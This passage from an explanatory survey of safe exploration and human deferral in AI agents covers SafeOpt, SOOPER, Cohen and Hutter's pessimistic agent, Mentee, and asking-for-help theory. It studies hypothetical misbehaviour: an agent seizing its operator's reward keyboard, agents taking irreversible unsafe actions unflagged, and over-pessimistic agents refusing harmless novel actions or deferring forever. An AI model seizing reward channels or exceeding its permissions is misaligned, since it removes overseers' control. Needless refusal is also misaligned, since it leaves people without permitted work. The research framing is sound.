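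For example, suppose an agent is pushing a cart towards a wall 3 metres away, and a push of size *u* moves the cart *b*·*u* metres. The true value of the gain *b* is 1, but the agent knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Policy set | Condition | Pushes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Safe under every plausible model | Up to 2 |
| True | Safe for the actual system | Up to 3 |
| Optimistic | Safe under at least one plausible model | Up to 6 |

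The sets are nested: pessimistic ⊆ true ⊆ optimistic. A policy that is safe under every plausible model is safe under the true one, as long as the true model is among them. And a policy that is safe under the true model is safe under at least one plausible model, namely that one. The agent cannot see the true set, but it can compute the other two and knows that the true set lies between them. (The full definitions also require a small safety margin for the true and optimistic sets.)

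The agent acts only on pessimistic policies. Among these, it looks for one that would reach a highly uncertain state under at least one plausible model. Suppose the cart's agent is trying to learn about the floor near the wall. A push of 2 would take the cart there if *b* were 1.5, and the cart would not hit the wall under any plausible gain.

The agent learns something whatever happens. If the cart arrives, the agent can take its measurement. If the cart stops after 2 metres, the agent learns that *b* is 1, so it can certify a push of 3 and reach the wall region next time.

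Prajapat and colleagues make this argument precise for longer plans. Suppose the agent knew the dynamics to within an error ε<sub>c</sub> everywhere along its path. After *h* steps, the real path could then differ from the plan by at most

(ε<sub>c</sub> + η)(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*<sup>*h*−1</sup>),

where η bounds the noise and *L* limits how much the system can magnify a small difference in one step. A larger deviation means that the agent passed through at least one state it did not understand well, and it now has data from there. A smaller deviation means that it came close to the uncertain state it was aiming for. To allow for a near miss, the agent aims for states whose uncertainty exceeds ε<sub>c</sub> by a suitable margin.

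The allowance can become large. With *L* = 1.1 and no noise, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to about 0.57 over 20 steps. When *L* is above 1, the theoretical exploration time also grows exponentially with the plan's length.

Every round therefore yields at least one informative measurement, and after a finite number of these the uncertainty falls below the chosen tolerance. With high probability, the agent stays safe throughout, stops exploring after a bounded number of rounds, and can then certify every truly safe policy that it could have reached by gradual expansion. It never needs anyone to reset it to a starting position.

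### Learning only what the task requires

Learning everything that is safe to learn can take a long time, so Prajapat and colleagues also present SageDynX, which stops earlier. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with a reward it can guarantee. If the two are close, the agent stops because further exploration could gain little. Otherwise it gathers more data, preferably near the path that looks best under the most optimistic of those models. The agent always keeps a safe way back but does not have to return between measurements.

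In simulation, SageDynX controlled a drone following a heart-shaped path through aerodynamic disturbances and a car following a race track. One comparison controller did no learning. Another explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task. Averaged over 10 runs, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of either, measured against a controller that knew the exact dynamics. Computing one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough to use while driving.

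The algorithm used in the experiments differs slightly from the one the theorem covers. A computer cannot check infinitely many plausible models, so the program checks a sample of them. The theory requires tighter limits to make up for the models the sample misses. Prajapat and colleagues left out the tighter limits and chose the number of samples so that the approximation worked well. The safe runs are therefore good evidence for the method, but the formal guarantee does not cover them.

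### Falling back on an old policy

An agent may already have a dull but safe way of doing its task, perhaps one trained in a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, limits the total amount of unsafe behaviour, such as hitting obstacles, in an episode.

Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the old policy from then on. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11, and the old policy chooses the action instead. (The algorithm also discounts later costs, which this example ignores.)

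The agent plans in a learned model of the world, where crashes are harmless, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A simulated episode ends wherever the old policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering this fallback when it can do better safely. In tests without this ending, the agent kept incurring high costs because its training included no signal that it had triggered the fallback.

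Wendl and colleagues varied the size of the curiosity bonus in a task where a cart swings a pendulum upright. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The agent explored too little to enlarge its safe options when the bonus was small, and used too many episodes for exploration when it was large. The size of the bonus mattered less as the number of episodes grew, since an agent with more time can make up for the episodes it used to explore.

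An oversized curiosity bonus is much less dangerous here than in the dual controller described earlier. It reduces reward but does not break the safety limit. SOOPER's safety proof holds whatever the planner proposes, because a separate check determines whether the agent carries it out.

SOOPER also worked on hardware, where Wendl and colleagues used it to train a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second. Over five runs, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the initial one, and the car kept to the cost limit throughout training.

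The old policy helps the agent learn as well as keeping it safe. In a simulated navigation task, a hand-written fallback that only braked also kept the agent within its limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with a fallback that already had some ability to reach goals. Agents that had to learn their new policy from scratch did not succeed within the 200 episodes allowed.

SOOPER's guarantee is weaker than SageDynX's in that it limits only the expected total cost of an episode. An unlucky episode can exceed the limit, and a single unsafe moment is acceptable if the rest of the episode is safe enough. SOOPER also needs a reset between episodes.

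### Being optimistic about danger as well

Caution can keep an agent from finding the safest solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but a guard sometimes appears and raises it to 20. The long route always has a cost of 4. The agent must keep its cost below 5 even in the worst 5% of episodes, so it should take the long route.

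When the guard appeared 15% of the time, the short route had an average cost of 4.7, and an agent that considered only averages always took it. A risk-averse agent found the long route in 60% of its training runs. In the rest, it settled on taking neither route, probably because it overestimated the long route's cost and explored too little to correct the mistake. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in cautious controllers.

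McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm, ORAC, explores using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. It found the long route in every run. When the guard was present only 10% of the time, ORAC succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 30% for the risk-averse agent.

ORAC gives up safety during training by entering uncertain places that SafeOpt would avoid, on the chance that they are safe. In the stimulator example, an optimistic view of safety would exclude nothing, since the upper bound of 1 + 0.5*x* keeps rising with *x*. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment. This is reasonable in a simulator, where meeting the guard harms nobody, but not when the agent is exploring on a patient.

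Even the final policy may still be unsafe. In a harder navigation task with a cost limit of 10, ORAC's average cost in the worst quarter of episodes was 12.7. The risk-averse agent also exceeded the limit, at 11.4.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

Each of the guarantees depends on knowledge that the agent cannot safely acquire for itself.

| Method | Starting knowledge of safety | What it keeps within the limit while learning |
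|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Some safe settings | Every setting it measures |
| CoLSAFE-MDP | Some safe cells | Every cell it enters |
| SageDynX | A safe region and a way to stay in it | Every state and input |
| SOOPER | A safe policy | Expected total cost of each episode |
| ORAC | None | Nothing guaranteed |

Without a known safe start, the agent has no basis for its first action. SageDynX requires a controller that can stay in the starting region under every plausible model and steer between any two points in it. The proof about reward also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics there quite accurately. These assumptions are realistic for a drone that can hover, but less so for a machine that nobody has operated before.

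The bounds must also be calibrated, meaning that they contain the truth as often as their stated confidence level implies. Theory gives a formula for SafeOpt's β, but using it requires knowing a limit on the unknown function's complexity, and people rarely do. The resulting bounds can also be so wide that the algorithm cannot explore. Programmers have therefore tended to set β to a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

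Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β = 2, and 2,862 of the runs made at least one unsafe measurement. The limit they gave the algorithm on the function's slope was slightly higher than necessary, so the choice of β was the likely cause. In a related test with 100 functions, the bounds failed to contain the true function in 27% of cases on average. This rate varied enormously between functions, so if a β works well on one problem, that is little evidence that it will work well on the next.

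They propose a version of SafeOpt whose safety depends on the slope limit but not on the complexity limit. A slope limit is easier to understand, but somebody still has to supply it. If the stimulator's score can really change by 0.8 per unit, it may reach 0 at *x* = 1.25, and the machine's first measurement at *x* = 2 could hurt the patient. The machine cannot find the right limit by experiment, because it would need the limit to know which experiments are safe.

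Some versions don't use a slope limit. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes a drone's controller using only the bounds from the statistical model. Those bounds still depend on the model's smoothness assumption, which is that similar settings give similar results. For a software agent, that assumption may be false, because one delete command can remove a single file while another that differs by one character erases a whole disk.

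### Why the agent never finds a separate safe region

Suppose the stimulator becomes uncomfortable just above *x* = 5 but comfortable again from *x* = 6, and the best setting is *x* = 9, with a score of 1.5. SafeOpt will never find that setting, even with perfect measurements and unlimited time.

The same slope limit that allowed the machine to explore prevents any measurement below *x* = 5 from certifying a setting above it. The score is 0 at *x* = 5 and changes by at most 0.5 per unit, so at any lower setting it is at most 0.5(5 − *x*). A score of that size certifies settings up to a distance of 5 − *x*, which ends at 5. At *x* = 4, for example, the score is at most 0.5, which certifies at most one more unit.

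Optimism does not help, because it only chooses among certified settings. When the machine has explored everything up to 5, its upper bound at *x* = 9 is still 2, twice the score at *x* = 0. The score there may be much better, but the machine is not allowed to test it.

An agent that moves only through safe steps may never reach some safe options, and researchers build this limit into their definition of success. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) aims for the best setting within the largest safe set reachable from the starting point. Prajapat and colleagues similarly promise to find only the safe policies that are connected, through a continuous chain of safe policies, to ones the agent can already certify. A motorcyclist who wants to jump a ditch faces the same difficulty. Stopping at the edge is safe and so is jumping at full speed, but the rider can't work up to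 the jump gradually because the slower attempts would land in the ditch.

An agent needs outside information to cross such a gap safely. SafeOpt accepts any set of safe starting points, including ones that are not adjacent. If a clinician knows from other patients that *x* = 9 is comfortable, the machine can add that setting to its safe set and explore outwards from there as well.

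## When should an agent hand a decision to a person?

An agent defers when it lets a mentor choose its action. For example, a clinician might choose a machine's next setting instead of just telling it that a distant setting is safe. Several theorists have worked out when an agent should defer if some mistakes are irreversible, and how rarely it can defer without risking disaster.

### Why a good average is not enough

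Suppose an agent has a 99.99% chance of getting through each step without an irreparable mistake. Its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.37. To have a 99% chance, it would need to cut the risk per step to about one in a million.

Most learning theory sets an easier target, requiring only that the average regret per step shrink to zero. An agent that makes √*T* mistakes in *T* steps meets this target. Suppose each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal. Over 10,000 steps the agent makes 100 mistakes and has a 37% chance of surviving. Over a million steps it makes 1,000 mistakes, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but its chance of surviving falls to about 1 in 23,000.

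Designers cannot count on an agent to notice trouble in time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 runs of AI agents on long tasks. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it. Of the unsafe actions in the study, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. A rule that relied on the agent to flag a risk would have caught very few of these actions.

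Caution alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, every algorithm fails either in this world or in the one with the actions swapped. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A mentor who knows which action is right can resolve it with a single demonstration.

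### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* has a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any course of action. It also has a set of mentor-models, which predict what the mentor would do. At every step it goes through the following procedure:

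1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. (This β has nothing to do with the one in SafeOpt.)
2. It computes each policy's expected reward under every model it has kept, and takes the lowest figure as that policy's pessimistic value. It picks the policy whose pessimistic value is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
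4. It defers if the mentor's figure exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if its best pessimistic value is 0.

For example, suppose the assistant may either delete the folder from the first section or move it to an archive disk. It has three world-models, and values lie between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Probability | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
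| Junk | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Junk, but a program expects to find the folder | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Only copy of needed records | 0.06 | 0 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.9, the first two models are enough, since they cover 0.94. The worst value for deleting is 0.7 and the worst for archiving is 0.6, so the assistant prefers to delete. At β = 0.95, it has to include the third model. The worst value for deleting is now 0 and the worst for archiving is 0.5, so it prefers to archive.

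The assistant may still defer. Suppose it expects the mentor to delete the folder, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. With probability 0.8 it draws the first world, where the mentor would get 0.9. That is 0.4 more than the assistant's own 0.5, so it defers if the random amount is below 0.4, which happens a fifth of the time. Across all three worlds, the probability that it defers is about 17%. If the archive disk might also fail, giving archiving a worst value of 0 too, it would defer for certain.

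The agent decides whether to defer by comparing its own plan with the mentor's. It judges its own plan by the most pessimistic model it has kept, but judges the mentor's by a model drawn at random from everything it believes. This favours deferring whenever the agent is unsure. As evidence accumulates, the models it keeps all come to predict correctly what its own policy will do, and the bias towards deferring disappears.

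Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

### How much pessimism safety requires

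The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause the first occurrence of such an event. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The proof that curiosity ends in destruction uses an imaginary world where an untried action leads to the maximum reward, which forces the agent to try it. This proof reverses the idea with an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation can rule this world out before the event happens. As long as the agent keeps it among its models, any plan that immediately causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

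The probability that the agent respects the precedent throughout its life is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*,

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to this doom world. Suppose *w* is one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.000001, so β has to be at least 0.99999999.

A long period in which the mentor takes every action would help. The true model and the doom world predict the same observations then, so their probabilities rise by the same factor. If the true model rose from one in a thousand to nearly 1, the doom world would rise from one in a million to nearly one in a thousand, and a β of 0.99999 would be enough.

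But a β this high also admits doom worlds for many harmless events, because the theorem applies to good and bad novelties alike. An assistant that must not be the first to wipe a disk may also refuse to be the first to use a new file format. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen acknowledges that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. The researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the work in a comment there, says that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may end up always deferring.

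That does not contradict the proof that deferring dies out, because the proof covers only the limit of infinite time. The more pessimistic the agent is, the more it must observe before it starts to act, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long that takes. Their agent is also impossible to compute except with very simple sets of models.

Cohen suspects that much less pessimism would prevent some important failures. For example, an agent whose operator types in its rewards at a keyboard might believe that reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, or only on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses would expect little reward from doing so, because under the first one the operator would be unhappy. β only has to be high enough to include that first hypothesis,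 which is probably not an exotic one. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument.

### Mentee and the value of watching

Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues proposed as an alternative to reckless exploration, instead hands a decision to its mentor when it expects to learn from what the mentor does.

Mentee measures learning by how much its beliefs would change, both about the world and about the mentor's policy. Let *G<sub>m,k</sub>* be the information that it expected, *k* steps ago, from letting the mentor act for *m* steps. Its probability of deferring is

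Σ<sub>*m*≥1</sub> Σ<sub>0≤*k*<*m*</sub> [1/(*m*²(*m* + 1))] · min(1, η*G<sub>m,k</sub>*/*m*),

where η is a constant that sets how eager it is to ask. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the total is a valid probability. The sum covers every length *m* because some facts come to light only after a long sequence of actions. It also looks back over the last *m* steps, so that once a lesson has begun, Mentee remains likely to let the mentor finish it.

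Mentee is guaranteed to eventually do at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring is guaranteed to go to zero. This probability goes to zero because Mentee starts with a finite number of bits of uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a fixed amount from the mentor, it would keep deferring until it had learned more than there was to learn, which is impossible. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, so it won't choose a worse one.

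Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 75% of the time, and others held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps on average, collected more reward than the mentor, and beat three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. However, the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser, and Mentee was slow to return.

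The mentor in this test was perfectly safe but almost useless at the task, which shows that people can be good mentors without being experts. However, Mentee is curious in questioning without being especially cautious in action. Only its exploration is safe. When it isn't deferring, it maximises ordinary expected reward with no allowance for the worst case, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a bad generalisation could still destroy it.

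### An advisor who is never fatal and sometimes right

Kosoy proves a stronger result from stronger assumptions. The agent chooses among a finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both a world with finitely many states and the habits of an advisor. The advisor must be "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has at least some fixed chance of taking the best long-term action.

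The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because a sane advisor never does anything fatal. If the advisor would never take the action under some remaining hypothesis, the agent delegates to the advisor. It then observes what the advisor does and what happens, and drops hypotheses that have become too improbable.

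The agent asks only whether a trustworthy person might do the same thing in its situation, so it doesn't need to work out why an action is dangerous.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than against the advisor. As the agent's planning horizon grows, average regret falls at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the horizon, while the number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root. Lengthening the horizon 10,000-fold would thus multiply delegations by about ten and divide average regret by ten. Delegating every decision would not achieve this, because an advisor who picks at random counts as sane if every action is harmless, and an agent that always delegated to that advisor would never do better than chance.

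The main restriction is that the list of hypotheses must be finite. The bounds grow with the length of the list raised to about the power 1.5, so a list 100 times as long makes them about 1,000 times worse. The agent also has to be tuned in advance to a particular horizon.

### Why occasional questions fail in general

A real assistant will seldom see exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to apply a mentor's answer to new cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the new one.

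Write μ(*x*, *y*) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe in situation *x* with action *y*, and *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L*·‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Suppose an agent reads X-rays and *L* is 0.01 per millimetre. If the agent treats a 3.1 mm spot the way a doctor treated a 3 mm one, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most 0.001. *L* resembles the slope limit in SafeOpt, except that the agent doesn't need to know *L*.

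The agent tries to maximise the product of μ over all steps, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, an agent's worst-case regret goes to 1 if the fraction of steps on which it asks questions shrinks to zero. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though a mentor who is certain to avoid one is available.

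To see why, let *L* be 1 and let situations be points spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action, and that knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent work out the others. Because of local generalisation, the wrong action can add at most 1/20,000 to the chance of catastrophe in the middle of a section, and at most 1/40,000 on average.

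If the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections have no answer in them. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each guess carries little risk, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all of them is about *e*<sup>−11.25</sup>, or 1 in 77,000.

### When the mentor's habits can be learned

That construction works only if the mentor's choices follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, a mentor might delete log files older than some cutoff and keep the rest, so the agent has to learn only the cutoff.

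Even this class is unlearnable if an adversary chooses the files. The adversary can always present a file whose age lies between the oldest that the mentor is known to keep and the youngest it is known to delete, and can repeat this forever. The theorem therefore requires either that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many errors even an adversary can force, or that it has finite VC dimension and the situations are "smooth". VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible pattern of answers, and it is 1 for the cutoff rule. Smoothness means that the situations are spread out to some degree, so an adversary cannot keep choosing files from the narrow gap between the two known ages.

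The algorithm combines two safeguards:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. This limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's.
- Before it acts, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If even that one is too different, it asks. This limits how dangerous any one error can be.

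In the X-ray case, suppose the agent asks whenever the nearest example is more than 0.1 mm away, and it makes 100 errors. Each error adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most 0.1. With a threshold of 0.01 mm, 100 errors would add at most 0.01, but the agent would need more examples.

With the right threshold, the agent's total regret and how often it asks for help both go to zero as the time horizon grows. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a class of policies when nothing is at stake can also learn that class when mistakes are fatal, if it can ask for help.

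### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations and counts only catastrophes. But an agent's actions change what it faces next, and people want it to be useful as well as safe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to worlds with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They used the comparison with a mentor's total reward described in the first section.

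The proof starts with any standard algorithm that receives the correct answer after every step and adapts it to receive answers only when it asks. Adding the similarity check then gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Without further changes, this algorithm also earns nearly as much as the mentor, because any agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense does so.

The guarantee against catastrophe also limits how much reward the agent loses, even though an agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. This is because the guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone". The total chance of straying from where the mentor would go therefore goes to zero as the horizon *T* grows. Straying can lose at most *T* units of reward, so the expected loss grows more slowly than *T*, and the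 average loss per step goes to zero.

It vanishes slowly, however. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>. Ignoring constants, this gives the following rates over a million steps:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the rate takes about 4 million times as many steps, because the agent needs an example near every situation it may meet, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a stock of past data could replace many of the questions.

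The theorem also assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly, even for near-identical commands like the two deletions in the previous section. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem, so nobody can yet build an agent that meets this assumption.

### When the mentor is wrong

All these agents ask the mentor to choose an action rather than approve one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may be unable to recognise a dangerous plan but still be very unlikely to carry it out, because it is complicated and unfamiliar. For example, a system administrator might approve a forty-line script that wipes a disk, but would be very unlikely to write one by accident. Deferring therefore relies less on a person's ability to recognise danger than the permission prompts described in the first section do, although it takes more of their time.

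The methods differ in what they require of the person who chooses.

| Method | What the mentor must be like | Long-run performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Never causes the event that designers fear | At least the mentor's |
| Mentee | Safe to follow while exploring | At least the mentor's |
| Kosoy's agent | Never fatal, and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible |
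| Plaut and colleagues' agents | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Close to the mentor's |

None of these designs protects against a fatal error by the mentor, and an agent may repeat some of the mentor's errors. The pessimistic agent's guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it. Kosoy's agent may treat a mentor's harmful action as proof that the action is safe, because none of its hypotheses allows for a mentor who does harm.

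Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor is 99.99% safe at each step, an agent with zero regret still has only a 0.37 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. They argue that it may be better to abandon the application if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe. Their agents never see rewards, so they cannot discover that a mentor's habit is wasteful. The pessimistic agent, Mentee, and Kosoy's agent see rewards and can improve on a mentor who is safe but inefficient.

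A mentor who changes over time is a problem mainly for methods that assume the mentor's habits are fixed. The pessimistic agent and Mentee allow the mentor's choices to depend on the whole history, so they can handle a person who grows careless after a hundred questions, as long as one of their mentor-models describes such a person. But an agent that correctly predicts this carelessness still has no safer person to ask.

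### When the mentor is slow or absent

In each of these models, the mentor acts within the same step as the request. The theorems cover the number of questions but not the time spent waiting for answers. A person may take an hour to reply or never reply, so the agent needs something it can safely do while it waits, indefinitely if necessary.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no mentor, because giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical. At each step the agent can follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

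An agent that tries its policy on the first step without checking how familiar the situation is can provably have infinite expected regret. This happens when very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite. If every situation is far from anything familiar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. Its only safe course is to abstain every time, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will approach zero.

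Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting wherever the evidence already shows harm. The region is larger when the agent has a longer time horizon, because it can tolerate a larger mistake. The algorithm's average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, as in the work with mentors.

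This approach works only if abstaining is safe. An assistant can leave a folder alone overnight, but a self-driving car on a motorway has to keep making decisions. Abstaining also doesn't show the agent what would have happened if it had acted. The agent may therefore pass up a useful action outside its trusted region forever, much as the cautious controller did, when one answer from a mentor would have corrected it.

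## Which questions should an agent ask about what people want?

An agent that learns what a person wants can use that knowledge in many situations, while a mentor's choice of action teaches it what to do in one kind of situation. In reward learning, the agent assigns a probability to each objective the person might have and updates these probabilities on evidence, such as a comparison between two behaviours, a correction, a rating or a direct answer.

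Answering questions takes people's time, so the agent has to choose its questions well. It also has to act sensibly while it is still partly uncertain about what they want. A line of work that began in 2017 addressed both problems, at first in separate papers.

### A stated reward as evidence

People often state their objectives badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only maps of dirt and grass in mind and forgets about lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava, because nothing in the function reliably penalises it.

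Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well on the maps she had in mind. The probability that *w* is the true reward is then

P(*w* | stated reward) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β·*U*(*w*)) / *Z*(*w*).

*U*(*w*) is the value, according to *w*, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training maps. β measures how good Alice is at stating rewards, and *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well her other possible statements would have done. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it have the same *U*, so both remain plausible given Alice's statement.

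The robot then chooses the path with the best worst case among the plausible rewards:

path\* = argmax<sub>path</sub> min<sub>*w*</sub> *R<sub>w</sub>*(path).

Suppose each step loses 1 point, and the robot can reach the target in 4 steps across one lava cell or in 8 steps around it. The robot assigns a 2% probability to a reward function that subtracts 100 points for crossing lava, and 98% to one that treats lava as harmless. The expected score is −6 for crossing and −8 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. In the worst case, crossing scores −104 and the detour still scores −8, so the pessimistic robot takes the detour.

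A pessimistic robot, unlike one that maximises expected value, needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every score under one hypothesis doesn't change what Alice prefers, but it can change which hypothesis is the worst. If the designer scores standing still as 0 under every hypothesis, the robot moves only when it expects a gain even in the worst case. The reference point therefore acts as the robot's default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each path with average behaviour on the training maps. They suspect this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

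In simulation, the pessimistic robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each terrain. It did worse when its only information about terrain came from a classifier with no category for lava. The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, because they are as absent from the training maps as lava is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this.

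### Asking the designer to compare

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how an agent can choose which questions to ask. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, a reward that penalises only price and layovers is enough to make the agent choose the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so she leaves overnight flights out of the reward.

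Knowing which flight is best doesn't tell the agent how much Alice dislikes flying overnight. The agent therefore asks about flights she would not otherwise consider. It offers her two reward functions, one that would make it choose a $6 overnight flight and another that would make it choose an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

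The agent picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty:

EIG(*q*) = *H*(*b*) − Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y* | *q*, *b*) · *H*(*b<sub>y</sub>*).

As before, *b* is the agent's current belief and *b<sub>y</sub>* is its belief after answer *y*. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ P log₂ P over the possibilities. Mindermann and colleagues compute the same quantity from the answers instead, as the agent's uncertainty about what Alice will say minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. Without the subtraction, a question that Alice would answer at random would score highly even though her answer gives no information about her reward.

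The tests used simulated users choosing among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. Even randomly chosen comparisons between a few reward functions led to better decisions on new flights than the original method after as few as five queries. Actively chosen comparisons did better still. Alice can also answer by adjusting the weight of one feature while the agent holds the others fixed, which may be easier than comparing two functions that differ in many ways.

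But this agent plans with the average of the plausible rewards, so it asks questions but doesn't plan pessimistically. It also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, which leaves the lava problem unsolved. Later work addressed both gaps. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the agent propose new environments to the designer, chosen for the information her response would give. A map with lava would prompt Alice to say what she thinks of lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines both halves of the pattern, using active queries and a policy that avoids actions whose reward is uncertain.

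These methods are now mostly of historical interest because they require a designer to write objectives as numerical weights on a list of features, and most people give today's agents instructions in ordinary language. Agents still face the problem of choosing good questions.

### Information gain and the value of information

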